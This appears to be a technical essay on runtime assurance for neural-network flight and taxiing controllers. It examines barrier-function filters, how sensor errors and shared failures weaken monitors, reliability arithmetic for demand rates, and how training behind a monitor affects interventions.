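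Even 99.8 percent is far short of one loss per 100,000 hours. But each test yields a measurement, not just a pass or fail. If the measured pull-ups average 30 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1, the bound of 24 m/s² lies six standard deviations below the average. A bell curve can't be trusted that far from the average, but the measurements are still much stronger evidence than a count of successes.

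The tests need not be dangerous, because the floor can be an imaginary one well above the ground. A team testing a filter on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, set the floor at 18,700 feet. Air at that height is about 56 percent as dense as at sea level, so the wing produces less lift at the same true airspeed than near the ground. A lift limit measured there would therefore be conservative at lower altitudes. The MIL-HDBK-516C study calls for simulation evidence that the filter's simple model is sufficient, and flights like these are a good way to validate that simulation.

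### What happened when filters ran on imperfect models

The most relevant experiment is the VISTA flights of September 2024. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report 14 test points over five flights, which they believe were the first use of barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot acted as the primary controller and deliberately tried to break the limits.

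The filter predicts its backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, from the current state. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share is

λ = e^(−βh),

where h measures how close the predicted turn comes to breaking a limit and β is a tuning constant. Far from every limit λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally, while at the edge it is one and the backup has full control.

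The vehicle model has eight variables: three attitude angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor (lift divided by weight, in g). It treats the aircraft as a point mass with zero angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). It leaves out wind, has no equation for airspeed, and represents the aircraft's response to each command as a simple lag.

In the tests that the paper describes in detail, the altitude limits and the geofence held throughout. The load factor was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, but it overshot by fractions of a g when the pilot pulled hard. The team had limited only the commanded load factor, because in their model the real one follows the command without overshooting. The actual actuators behave in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues write that a margin on the command or a better actuator model would remove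 the violations.

The filter also reduced performance somewhat. It began to act relatively far from the floor, and the aircraft bobbed gently up and down while the pilot pushed against the limit. The team could have damped the motion by giving the backup more control near the edge, but they preferred to leave the pilot more authority. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the team hopes to prevent by limiting pitch and angle of attack. The model had no equation for airspeed, and a pull-up weakens quickly as speed falls.

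These results are encouraging for a model this crude, but 14 successes in 14 attempts are still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 81 percent. They also cover only one aircraft in one month's weather. The model omits wind, which could matter a great deal at a geofence. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s and banked at 60 degrees takes about 18 seconds to turn through 90 degrees, and a 30 m/s wind towards the fence would carry it about 550 m further in that time.

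Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their assurances depend on the model. They cite work on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots, where filters built on drastically simplified models kept the full machines safe in practice. Most of those machines have no wing that can stall, so the comparison is weakest near stall, where a fighter's dynamics are hardest to model.

Experiments on smaller robots show the same pattern of small errors and small violations. In *ORN-CBF* (2025), a ground robot avoided obstacles using a barrier function learned from synthetic data. The function's value sometimes dipped slightly below zero because of model mismatch and sensor noise, but a small buffer zone prevented any collision. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests of a filter on a humanoid that weighed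 102 kg but was modeled at 96 kg, an error of about 6 percent. The robot balanced on one leg and avoided obstacles while a person controlled it remotely.

A 6 percent error in mass is much smaller than the 20 percent error in the floor example, and anyone with a scale can check mass. An error that nobody has measured is a harder test for a bounding model.

### Margins that adjust in flight

A bound that is too generous reduces the controller's performance, and one that is far too generous may leave no command that satisfies it. Two methods from 2026 start with a wide margin and narrow it as flight data arrive.

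Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, compare the predicted value of h with the observed one at every step. The loss is the amount by which the observed value falls short of the prediction. For each smaller margin they would like to use, they keep a running score of the evidence that losses seldom exceed it. In their worked example, the score starts at 1. Each step multiplies it by 1.05 if the loss stays within the margin and by 0.55 if the loss exceeds it. When the score reaches 20, the method certifies that the chance of exceeding the margin was below 10 percent per step, with at most a 5 percent risk of certifying wrongly. The score needs at least 62 steps to reach 20, and each loss that exceeds the margin cancels the gain from about 12 steps. The controller may check the score after every step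 without weakening the guarantee.

A 10 percent risk at every step is far too high for an aircraft, even though an exceedance does not by itself break a safety limit. To certify a risk of one in a million per step, even the fastest permitted setting needs about three million steps without an exceedance, or 83 hours at ten steps a second. At that setting, a single exceedance also permanently sets the score to zero. The certificate applies to some moment in the past, so to use it for the next command, the engineer has to know how quickly the risk could have risen since then. A sudden change in how the aircraft is flying could raise it a lot. Trakas and colleagues tested the method on simulated wheeled robots in corridors and mazes.

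Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, estimate unknown physical quantities such as mass or damping in flight, with a guaranteed limit on the error of each estimate. The filter uses these estimates to predict the backup maneuver and tightens its conditions to allow for the remaining error. The error limit narrows only when the flight data carry information about the quantity being estimated. Level cruise provides no information about maximum lift, so an aircraft may enter its first steep dive with the same uncertainty it had at takeoff.

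The extra margin can also be much larger than necessary. The paper's general bound on prediction error grows exponentially with time. In the floor example, with an uncertainty of 6 m/s², it allows for a combined error of 162 after the 3.3-second pull-up. The true error is at most 33 m in height and 20 m/s in descent rate, or 39 combined. Daş and colleagues present their bound as one possible choice, and engineers could derive a much tighter one for a maneuver this simple.

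Both methods start from a margin justified in advance. Trakas and colleagues assume a known safe margin that always leaves a usable command, and Daş and colleagues assume known lower and upper limits on every uncertain quantity. The methods can recover performance lost to a cautious bound, but they can't show that the bound was cautious enough.

### Where the advantage disappears

At a high enough angle of attack, a wing stalls, and pulling harder produces less lift. The two wings may not stall together, so the aircraft can also roll or yaw without a command. A backup for this region has to lower the nose before it pulls up, and its model needs at least the angle of attack, sideslip and airspeed. Test flights there risk the aircraft, so flight data are scarce, and engineers would have to rely on a detailed aerodynamic simulation where simulations are least reliable. The bounding model would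 then have much the same credibility problem as the training simulator. Engineers can avoid this by adding an angle-of-attack limit to the envelope. That works well for a transport, but a dogfighting controller may lose some of the maneuvers that made it worth training.

An aircraft's performance varies from flight to flight with the weapons it carries. Suppose a 12-tonne aircraft can lift four times its weight at a given speed. With three tonnes of weapons it can lift only 3.2 times its weight, so the net pull-up falls from 29 to 22 m/s² and the recovery from a 100 m/s dive takes about 60 m more height. Engineers could assume the heaviest load on every flight, but a lightly loaded aircraft would then start that recovery about 60 m higher than necessary. Auto GCAS instead accounts for the aircraft's mass and configuration, so the bound depends on correct loading data. Six stations that can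 each be empty or loaded give 64 configurations, some of them lopsided.

Battle damage is worse because nobody can measure it beforehand. If damage halved the lift of the same unloaded aircraft, its net pull-up would fall to about 10 m/s² and the recovery would take 560 m. A monitor that allowed for this on every flight would make low flying impossible, but without that allowance it would have no valid proof after the first serious hit. Adaptive methods are of limited help because Daş and colleagues treat the unknown quantities as fixed. If an estimator had narrowed its limits around the healthy aircraft, those limits would be wrong for the damaged one.

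Other aircraft are the hardest case because their behavior has to be bounded too, and their pilots may not cooperate. In the head-on example, the formula assumes the intruder flies no faster than 20 m/s. If it flies at 30 m/s, the sidestepping drone is only 30 m to one side when the gap closes to 50 m, and it loses the required separation.

A limit on another aircraft's motion that is based only on physics is easy to defend but often too loose to be useful. An enemy fighter that can accelerate at 90 m/s² may be up to 405 m from its predicted position after three seconds and 1,125 m after five. A tighter limit, such as one that assumes the lead pilot in close formation flies gently, requires evidence about how pilots behave, which pull-up tests cannot supply. For an enemy, some of that evidence would probably have to come from a simulation of tactics.

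### How much simulation evidence moves, and how much disappears

For a hazard like the floor, a monitor does remove the need for most of the simulation evidence. Without one, a program would need to show what the controller does in every situation that might lead it towards the ground. A fight between two aircraft, each with the eight variables of the VISTA model, has 16 variables, and trying just five values of each would take about 150 billion cases. With a monitor, the program would mainly need to test the pull-up, which depends mainly on speed, weight and altitude. Five values of each make 125 cases, which a test program can fly. Engineers would probably still use a detailed simulation to look for problems between the flown cases, but they can validate it against neighboring flights.

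Runtime assurance moves the need for evidence about the aircraft's maximum lift, its actuators and the wind from the training simulator to the model behind the envelope. Validating the simulator already covered these, but errors in them now matter more, because an optimistic bounding model can lead to the loss of an aircraft and not just another round of training. An envelope covering close combat at high angles of attack would need much more of the simulator's evidence, including evidence for limits on what the opponent might do. Runtime assurance would then remove little of the validation work except the need to study the controller itself.

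## Sensing, timing and independence of the monitor

The third premise of the argument is that the monitor has accurate state information, acts in time, and does not fail together with the primary controller. This is an assumption of the safety theorems. Even an accurate bounding model does not help if the monitor gives it the wrong altitude or acts on its output too late. For example, a verified monitor with a faulty altimeter will work as designed but enforce the floor at the wrong altitude.

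### What errors cost in the floor example

In the floor example, an aircraft descending at 100 m/s needs 217 m to recover, including the 50 m it loses during a half-second delay. If the delay is really 0.8 seconds, the aircraft loses 80 m before the pull-up begins and needs 247 m to recover. If the altimeter also reads 20 m too high, the monitor intervenes when the aircraft is only 197 m above the floor. The aircraft then crosses the floor still descending at 55 m/s and levels off 50 m below it.

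Errors in descent rate can have a larger effect. If the sensors report 90 m/s when the true rate is 100 m/s, the monitor acts at 180 m, which is 37 m too low. In a 200 m/s dive, the same 10 percent error makes it act 137 m too low, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the descent rate.

Engineers who know the largest possible errors can add them to the buffer. To allow for 20 m of altitude error, 10 m/s of descent-rate error and 0.3 seconds of extra delay together, the monitor would have to intervene at 310 m. By the 1.5-second criterion from the Auto GCAS tests, pilots would regard an intervention as a nuisance only at 367 m or higher, so the buffer can cover ordinary measurement error. Faults are harder to allow for because they may have no known limit. For example, no buffer can compensate for an altimeter that freezes at 1,000 m.

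### Steering down a runway by camera

As part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, Collins Aerospace demonstrated a monitor that draws on several sources of information. The demonstration was built on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway centerline from camera images, and the steering control uses this estimate. The runtime assurance system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

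The monitor could choose among three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing down reduces both the stopping distance and the sideways drift during braking. At 10 m/s, an aircraft that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, and if its nose points 10 degrees away from the centerline, it drifts 4.3 m sideways over that distance. At 5 m/s, it stops in about 6 m and drifts only 1.1 m. According to Collins Aerospace, a slower speed also gives the network time to improve its estimate and lets the monitor's uncertainty shrink.

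Three sources told the monitor where the aircraft was, and none of them used a neural network:

| Source | How it estimates distance from the centerline | When the monitor uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation (GPS) | Adds up measured velocity over time | By default |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the line by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
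| Inertial sensors | Add up measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |

Another monitor checked whether the current camera image resembled the network's training data. Its result helped determine when the network could resume after a temporary slowdown or stop.

To produce unsafe behavior, the team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images for a version run at 4 p.m. and only afternoon images for a version run at noon. Collins reports that the monitor intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. In the noon run, it slowed or stopped the aircraft based on its predicted distance from the centerline.

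Two components contained the switching logic. A selector continually picked the source with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager chose between normal, slow and halt. The engineers wrote a formal specification for each component, then used software to generate the component and a proof that it met the specification. They also checked the assume-guarantee contracts between components.

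These proofs establish that the selector and the contingency manager follow their rules, but they can't establish that the selected source is correct or that its stated confidence is justified. The tests don't show this either, because a change in sunlight disrupts a camera but not GPS. The demonstration is good evidence that a monitor can contain a badly trained network when the monitor's preferred sensor still works, but it provides little evidence about what happens when GPS is also wrong.

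The three sources also depend on one another. The system uses the vision estimate to reset the GPS position, and it starts the inertial estimate from the best value available from GPS or vision. Suppose the vision software mistakes a pavement seam 3 m to the left for the centerline. After a reset, the GPS estimate is also 3 m off. If the system then falls back on the inertial sensors, they start with the same error, so all three sources would give the same wrong position.

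The inertial estimate also worsens quickly on its own. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured sideways acceleration produces a sideways position error of 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute. The estimate can cover a short gap in the other sources but not a long taxi.

### NASA's analysis of a similar system

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, studied a similar system at NASA's Ames Research Center. They ran it in the X-Plane flight simulator, where each trip down the runway took about three minutes. They used a statistical model to choose the conditions for each new run, concentrating on those near the boundary between success and failure.

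The designers had trained one network only on images from 9 a.m. It performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in front of the camera. With the shadow in view, the system effectively stopped working. The threshold for success was lenient, at 40 feet (about 12 m) from the centerline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing required its own experimental taxiing network, TaxiNet, to stay within 1.5 m.

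He and Schumann also simulated dirt on the camera lens. One network performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, while another performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. They designed a monitor that switches from the first network to the second when it detects dirt in a critical area, and uses a conventional fallback only when neither network meets the requirements.

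The monitor checks about 30 requirements, such as these:

- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.
- The image must not be too dark, too bright or too blurred.
- The network's position estimate must not jump around or stay frozen.
- If the aircraft is near the right edge of the runway, it must not keep pointing further right for more than about ten seconds.

The time limit is questionable because it allows half an hour of operation after performance begins to fall. The runway-edge rule has a more serious problem, because it relies on the network's own estimates of position and heading. The monitor gets the aircraft's starting position and speed from a navigation system, which He and Schumann do not treat as verified, but their list of signals includes no independent measurement of sideways position during the run. If the aircraft is near the edge but the network estimates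 that it is on the centerline, the aircraft passes the check.

The monitor's timing suits a slow aircraft on a runway but not a fast one in the air. It reads its signals once a second and tolerates short lapses to avoid false alarms. In a shorter conference version of the study, He and Schumann give a rule that switches networks only after the image has stayed blurred for ten seconds. In that time, an aircraft rolling at 5 m/s covers 50 m, while one in the 100 m/s dive would descend a kilometer.

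### The Have Leash hazard analysis

Hobbs and colleagues looked for failures of this kind before anyone built their system. Their planned formation flight, with a learned wingman and a crewed lead, is called "Have Leash". Three layers protect the aircraft from the network:

1. A filter adjusts the network's commands to prevent collisions with the lead and keep the wingman inside the geofence.
2. An envelope monitor, consisting of the test aircraft's own safety trips, gives control to the safety pilot if a quantity such as angle of attack, airspeed or load factor exceeds its limit.
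3. The safety pilot can take over at any time, and also watches for problems that the filter does not cover, such as lingering in the lead's jet wash or losing sight of the lead.

The researchers used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control and not only as broken parts. Analysts draw every controller and signal in the system and ask how each command could be unsafe: if a controller gives it in the wrong situation, fails to give it, gives it too early or late, or keeps it up for too long. They then work out how each case could arise and write a requirement to prevent it. These are some of the cases that Hobbs and colleagues found:

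| Unsafe action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sends a command that leads to a collision | A position report contains a fault | The filter checks its inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and alerts the pilot if they are unreasonable |
| The filter corrects the network too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | The filter must finish within part of the slot |
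| The filter cannot prevent a violation | The crew turned it off, then on again when the aircraft was already too close | The interface checks for violations and warns the crew first |
| The network sends no command | The network has a fault | The filter works from the last command, or assumes that the aircraft continues its present maneuver |
| The envelope monitor fails to hand over control | The monitor has a fault | A faulty monitor switches to the pilot by default |
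| The pilot takes over too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the lead | The pilot ends the test early in such cases |

Several of these cases can occur while every component works as designed. For example, the crew could switch the filter on at the wrong moment. The analysis also found that a wrong status display could leave the pilot unaware that the aircraft needed a human at the controls. The researchers therefore added signals that show the crew which controller is in charge and whether the filter is intervening.

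The analysis also shows that the three layers share an input. The aircraft sends the same position reports to the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the pilot's instruments, so a sensor error could mislead the network and both automatic layers at once. To guard against this, the safety pilot must compare the instruments with the view out of the window, which the analysis calls a "redundant, heterogeneous source of truth". The pilot can do so because all the test flights take place in daylight and good visibility, with no adversary. An operational wingman would have no pilot on board, so the design would lose its only independent source of information.

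The wingman also depends on a data link for the lead's position. If the lead flies at 200 m/s and its report arrives 0.2 seconds late, the reported position is 40 m behind the true one. If the report carries a correct timestamp and velocity, the wingman can project the lead's position forwards, which reduces the error to 1 m even if the lead is accelerating at 50 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues require synchronized clocks and a check on the timestamps. They also require the components on board the wingman to use the same clock, which keeps their timing consistent, but a failure of that clock would affect all of them.

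If the wingman loses the lead's position, it must tell the lead pilot and follow a contingency plan, such as staying on its current path, loitering or returning to base. The researchers note that writing these plans is a substantial task. They describe their requirements as at an early research stage and leave designers to decide the acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary interventions. They identify ways the system could fail but do not estimate how likely they are.

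### Failures that the monitor and controller share

Shared failures matter because a monitor's benefit comes largely from its independence from the controller. Suppose the controller alone would fly into the ground once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those cases. If the two fail independently, the aircraft crashes once in a million hours. But if a navigation fault that causes both to fail occurs once in 10,000 hours, the crash rate rises to about one in 10,000 hours. That is a hundred times higher, and no improvement to the monitor's logic will reduce it.

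The network and the monitor can share more than sensors. If they run on the same computer, a crash can stop both, and a heavy calculation by the network can delay the monitor. An electrical fault can disable several systems at once, as it did in the F-16 that lost both its navigation and its Auto GCAS over South Korea in May 2023. A wrong terrain map will cause errors in every component that uses it.

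A later Collins project illustrates the problem with data links. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with two aircraft, in which a neural network and a conventional backup each proposed a route around the other aircraft. The runtime assurance software predicted the result of each route and selected one. The tests included a deliberately defective network. The system's diagram shows information about the other aircraft arriving by ADS-B, through which aircraft broadcast their own positions. An incorrect broadcast could mislead the network, the backup and the monitor together, and an enemy aircraft would not broadcast.

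The environment can also make components that share no hardware fail together. Fog, dust and low light make a network's images unlike its training data, and they also degrade the conventional vision software that might check the network. The monitor is therefore least reliable in some of the conditions where it is most needed. Multiplying the two failure rates as if the failures were independent would make the system look safer than it is.

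An opponent in combat may deliberately create such conditions by jamming navigation signals or supplying false ones. A missing signal is easier to handle because the monitor can detect the loss, rely on inertial sensors for a while, and enlarge its buffer as their error grows. A false signal may look normal, and a check for sudden jumps will not catch one that drifts slowly. Errors in horizontal position can matter as much as errors in altitude because the monitor looks up the terrain by position. Where the ground rises one meter in five, a horizontal error of 100 m puts the floor 20 m too low, as the altimeter error did in the floor example.

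A larger buffer keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground but also keeps it higher, where it may be easier to detect and attack. Navigation trouble in combat therefore worsens the drawbacks of a cautious monitor just when caution is most necessary. A backup that relies on few measurements helps. Rolling level and climbing requires measurements of attitude and airspeed but not position.

### Whether independent sensors solve the problem

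Advocates can reply that these are reasons to give the monitor its own sensors and computer, which engineers already know how to do. For many physical quantities this is a good answer. An aircraft can measure its height by air pressure, by radar echo from the ground and by satellite navigation, and these methods have different weaknesses. If two of them disagree, the monitor can detect an error, even if it can't determine which reading is wrong, and can act on the more cautious one. With three, it can usually identify the faulty one.

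The monitor needs sources that are independent all the way from the sensor to the monitor. Separate sensors that share a power supply, a clock or a reset signal can still fail together, as the links between the estimates in the Collins system show. Acting on the more cautious reading also causes nuisance interventions whenever one sensor is faulty. These problems are manageable, and engineers can test many of them on real equipment by disconnecting or falsifying one source at a time.

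A monitor cannot independently check a network's perception when no other sensor measures the quantity that matters. A camera may be the only instrument that can detect an obstacle on a runway, or a centerline at an airfield that has no accurate map. Cofer observes that perception is a strength of neural networks but also the hardest function to verify. The 2020 Collins presentation also raises doubt about whether engineers can always define a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network.

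*Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, attributes the difficulty to the size of vision networks, their lack of formal specifications and their sensitivity to small changes in the environment. Research on taxiing networks supports the last point. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a runway marking that led an aircraft off the runway, and covering the marking with a patch corrected the failure. In a 2020 Berkeley study of TaxiNet, however, a simulated tire mark had a negligible effect. An engineer would have had trouble predicting which of the two marks was dangerous.

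One alternative is to monitor the network's output. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed replacing the vision network with a simple worst-case or probabilistic description and calculating how the network must behave for the whole system to be safe. These conditions can then be used to monitor the real network's output. Such a monitor can catch erratic or inconsistent estimates, but a steady error is much harder to detect.

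The steering rule in *SAVER* (2024), which tests a method for checking neural networks on the TaxiNet system, shows why. The rule is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where φ is the steering angle, p the distance from the centerline in meters, and θ the heading error in degrees. Suppose the network always reports the aircraft 3 m too far to the right. The controller steers left until the reported distance is zero, so the aircraft settles 3 m to the left of the centerline, twice the deviation that Boeing allowed. From then on, the network reports no position error and no heading error, and its estimates neither jump nor oscillate. The output looks perfect because the controller has steered the aircraft to match the network's mistake.

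Inertial sensors might detect the initial sideways movement, but their error soon exceeds 3 m. A second camera helps if the fault is in the first camera, but not if fog or a misleading marking affects both. A second neural network trained on similar images may well make the same mistake. A ground vehicle's remaining option is to stop whenever conditions differ from those in which engineers tested the camera. Aircraft in flight cannot stop, so they would need a backup that can fly without the missing information.

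### When the monitor needs credible simulated sensor data

If engineers can measure the errors of the monitor's sensors directly, they do not need simulated sensor data for it. They can compare an altimeter with a surveyed height, or a GPS receiver with a more accurate instrument, and allow for the worst measured error plus a margin. The justification for the monitor then does not depend on the simulator that trained the network, however unrealistic its images were.

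This changes if engineers use simulated images to set the monitor's limits. He and Schumann took most of their thresholds from X-Plane runs, including the operating hours, the regions where dirt is dangerous and the conditions for switching networks. If the simulator's shadows or blur are unrealistic, the monitor will switch at the wrong time. A monitor that checks whether an image resembles the training data has a similar weakness if the training images were synthetic. It may reject ordinary real images as unfamiliar, or accept a dangerous one because the simulator and the real camera differ in ways the monitor does not measure.

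A simulator must also be credible if engineers use it to estimate how often two sensors fail together. A simulator that adds separate random noise to each sensor will make them look independent, because nothing in the model affects both. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers an aircraft taxiing at dusk on a wet runway with poor visibility, where the centerline markings may be hidden. Testing a camera-based monitor for that case requires a simulator that reproduces how water, low light and worn paint affect every camera at once.

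The limit of 2:30 p.m. shows how specific this evidence must be. Time of day is only a proxy for the angle of the sun, which also depends on the season. The TaxiNet benchmark in *SAVER* uses Grant County International Airport in Washington State, at about 47 degrees north. The noon sun there is about 66 degrees above the horizon in late June and 19 degrees in late December, so the same wing casts a noon shadow about six times as long in winter. To use one time limit all year, a team would have to show that the simulated shadows match real ones in every season, or run taxi tests with the real aircraft in December.

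## How often the controller calls on the envelope

Even a monitor with accurate sensors and a sound vehicle model will occasionally fail. The argument therefore also depends on its fourth premise, that the monitor and backup fail rarely enough however often the primary controller calls on them. How often the controller does so depends on what it learned.

### The accident rate

For a hazard that the envelope covers,

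accidents per hour = d × p + n × q.

Here d is the number of demands per hour and p is the probability that the monitor and backup fail on a demand. The second term covers nuisance interventions, where n is the number per hour and q is the probability that one causes an accident, for example by pulling a wingman up into its lead. Hazards outside the envelope cause additional accidents.

The table assumes a target of one accident per million hours and leaves out nuisance interventions for now. It shows what the monitor and backup must achieve to meet that target, and how many demands in a row they must handle without failure to demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence. The last column assumes about 16 recoveries per flight, the pace of the Auto GCAS tests.

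| Demands per hour | Allowed failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Test flights at the Auto GCAS pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,850 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 18,500 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 185,000 |

If testers waited for demands to arise naturally, each of the three cases would take about three million flight hours. Staging the demands takes far fewer, because a test pilot can dive at an imaginary floor repeatedly. On their own, the 1,670 recoveries in the Auto GCAS tests support a success rate of about 99.8 percent, which is enough only for a controller that makes no more than one demand in about 1,800 hours.

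Nuisance interventions alone can use up the whole allowance. If the monitor interrupts the controller unnecessarily once in ten hours, and one in 100,000 of these interruptions causes an accident, they cause one accident per million hours. A larger buffer lowers p but raises n, so beyond some point enlarging it makes the aircraft less safe.

### How the simulator returns to the safety case

Before a controller flies, the only estimate of its demand rate comes from simulation. Suppose the simulator predicts 0.01 demands an hour, and testers stage 30,000 dives to show that the monitor fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. If the real controller makes a demand every two hours, the accident rate could be 50 per million hours instead of the target of 1, even though the monitor performs as it did in the tests.

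A modest simulator error can make demands on the monitor frequent. In the floor example, the monitor assumes a net pull-up of 30 m/s² and intervenes 217 m above the floor in a 100 m/s dive. If the training simulator gives the aircraft 36 m/s², the recovery takes only 189 m, so the policy can learn to start pulling out at 200 m and still clear the floor every time in simulation. On the real aircraft, the monitor intervenes before the policy starts to pull out, so every such dive is a demand. At five dives an hour, p would have to be below 1 in 5 million.

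Putting the real monitor into the simulation would expose this error, but not the error of a simulated opponent that isn't aggressive enough to force the controller low.

Advocates of runtime assurance are right that the controller affects only how often the backup steps in, but that frequency affects the accident rate if the monitor sometimes fails.

A program can avoid relying on the simulated rate by assuming a pessimistic one, which leads to the stricter requirement in the table's last row. It can also enforce a limit on the number of demands. If the monitor latches at the first demand and the backup flies the aircraft home, a two-hour flight cannot contain more than one demand, whatever the controller learned. The allowed failure probability is then 1 in 500,000, and demonstrating this still takes 1.5 million failure-free demands.

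### A monitor that may be perfect

Tests cannot show such small probabilities, so engineers need credit for what they have proved about the monitor. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how to do this for a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is conventional software that presumably contains faults, so engineers claim only that it is reliable. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analyzed that they can plausibly claim it is perfect, meaning that it will not fail on any demand.

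Engineers cannot simply multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, since a difficult demand may defeat both. The result replaces one of the two numbers:

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the probability that A fails on the demand and p_B is the probability that B is not perfect. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so whenever the system fails, A has failed and B is imperfect.
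3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. If engineers know p_A, learning that fact would not change the chance that A fails on the next random demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

The bound is cautious because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.

When the two-channel model is applied to runtime assurance, the occasion is one flight hour, channel A is the primary controller, and channel B is the monitor and backup together. If the controller makes a demand in one hour out of 100, and engineers are 99.99 percent sure that the monitor and backup are perfect, the chance of an accident in any hour is at most one in a million, a figure calculated without any staged dives.

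It is hard to be 99.99 percent sure that the monitor is perfect. "Perfect" here means free of failure on the real aircraft, so a flawless proof is not enough if its bounding model is optimistic. The claim also excludes random hardware faults. If the monitor's processor fails on one demand in 10,000, that adds another accident per million hours. Because the whole fleet carries the same monitor, a flaw would cause several accidents.

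The assessor also has to know p_A and p_B, and errors in the two estimates may be correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that the developers misunderstood the flight conditions. If they understood the conditions, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001. If not, p_A is 0.01 and p_B is 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives 0.00026, but the average of the product is 0.0005, about twice as high.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the method to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". *Conservative bounds for the pfd* describes how to revise a cautious estimate for a two-channel system after a run of failure-free demands.

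A simple version of that revision, for the monitor and backup alone, shows how much proof and testing can do together. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that the monitor and backup are perfect, and then see them handle 1,670 representative demands without failure. The tests would probably have exposed a common flaw, and a very rare one adds little to the failure probability. In the worst case, a flaw affects about one demand in 1,600, and the expected failure probability is about 2.4 in 100,000. That would allow a demand every 24 hours, compared with one every 1,800 hours based on the tests alone. The comparison is rough because one figure is an expected value and the other a 95 percent limit. The 90 percent is also a judgment that somebody has to defend.

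The bound that Wan and colleagues proved holds for any controller, even a malicious one, so a good controller doesn't tighten it. For a one-hour mission, their two remaining error terms must together stay below one in a million. The product rule relaxes the requirement on the monitor and backup to one in 10,000, but only because the controller seldom makes a demand, which someone has to show. A program that uses the product rule therefore gives up a bound that holds for any controller.

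### Training with the monitor in place

The demand rate depends heavily on how engineers train the controller. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations. The agents controlled either a simulated pendulum or a simulated spacecraft that had to dock with another in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m away and had to obey a speed limit that was about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and fell as it got closer.

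These results are for two-dimensional docking with a common learning algorithm called PPO and a switching monitor that uses a precomputed envelope. Hamilton and colleagues evaluated each trained agent 100 times with the monitor on.

| How the agent trained | Steps with an intervention, per run | Length of run (steps) | Runs that docked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 269 | 451 | 60% |
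| No monitor, penalty for breaking a limit | 1.0 | 763 | 67% |
| Monitor, no penalty | 242 | 349 | 85% |
| Monitor, penalty for each intervention | 1.1 | 710 | 88% |
| Monitor, with its command recorded as the agent's own | 371 | 371 | 0% |

A penalty of 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, cut interventions by a factor of more than 200. Interventions were counted in control steps, so one long demand may account for many of them, but a change of this size would still determine whether a monitor's failure probability was acceptable. The penalized agents also took about twice as long to dock. Without a penalty, an agent trained behind a monitor can go fast and rely on the monitor to brake.

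Some agents came to depend on the monitor. With a switching monitor that predicts its backup's path in flight, agents trained without a penalty docked in 92 percent of runs with the monitor on and 34 percent with it off. Penalized agents docked in 73 and 46 percent, so the penalty did not reliably prevent dependence. In three dimensions, penalized agents did as well without the monitor as with it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the random seed used in training partly determines whether an agent becomes dependent.

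Hamilton and colleagues found that training without a monitor and penalizing broken limits was the most effective setup overall. If training has to be safe throughout, as it would on real hardware, they recommend using a monitor and penalizing each intervention. The second learning algorithm they tried, SAC, rarely learned to dock under any setup, probably because the rewards had been tuned for PPO. The monitor used the same equations as the simulator, and they left transfer to real robots for future work, so their intervention counts show how training can affect the number of interventions but not how many a real spacecraft would need.

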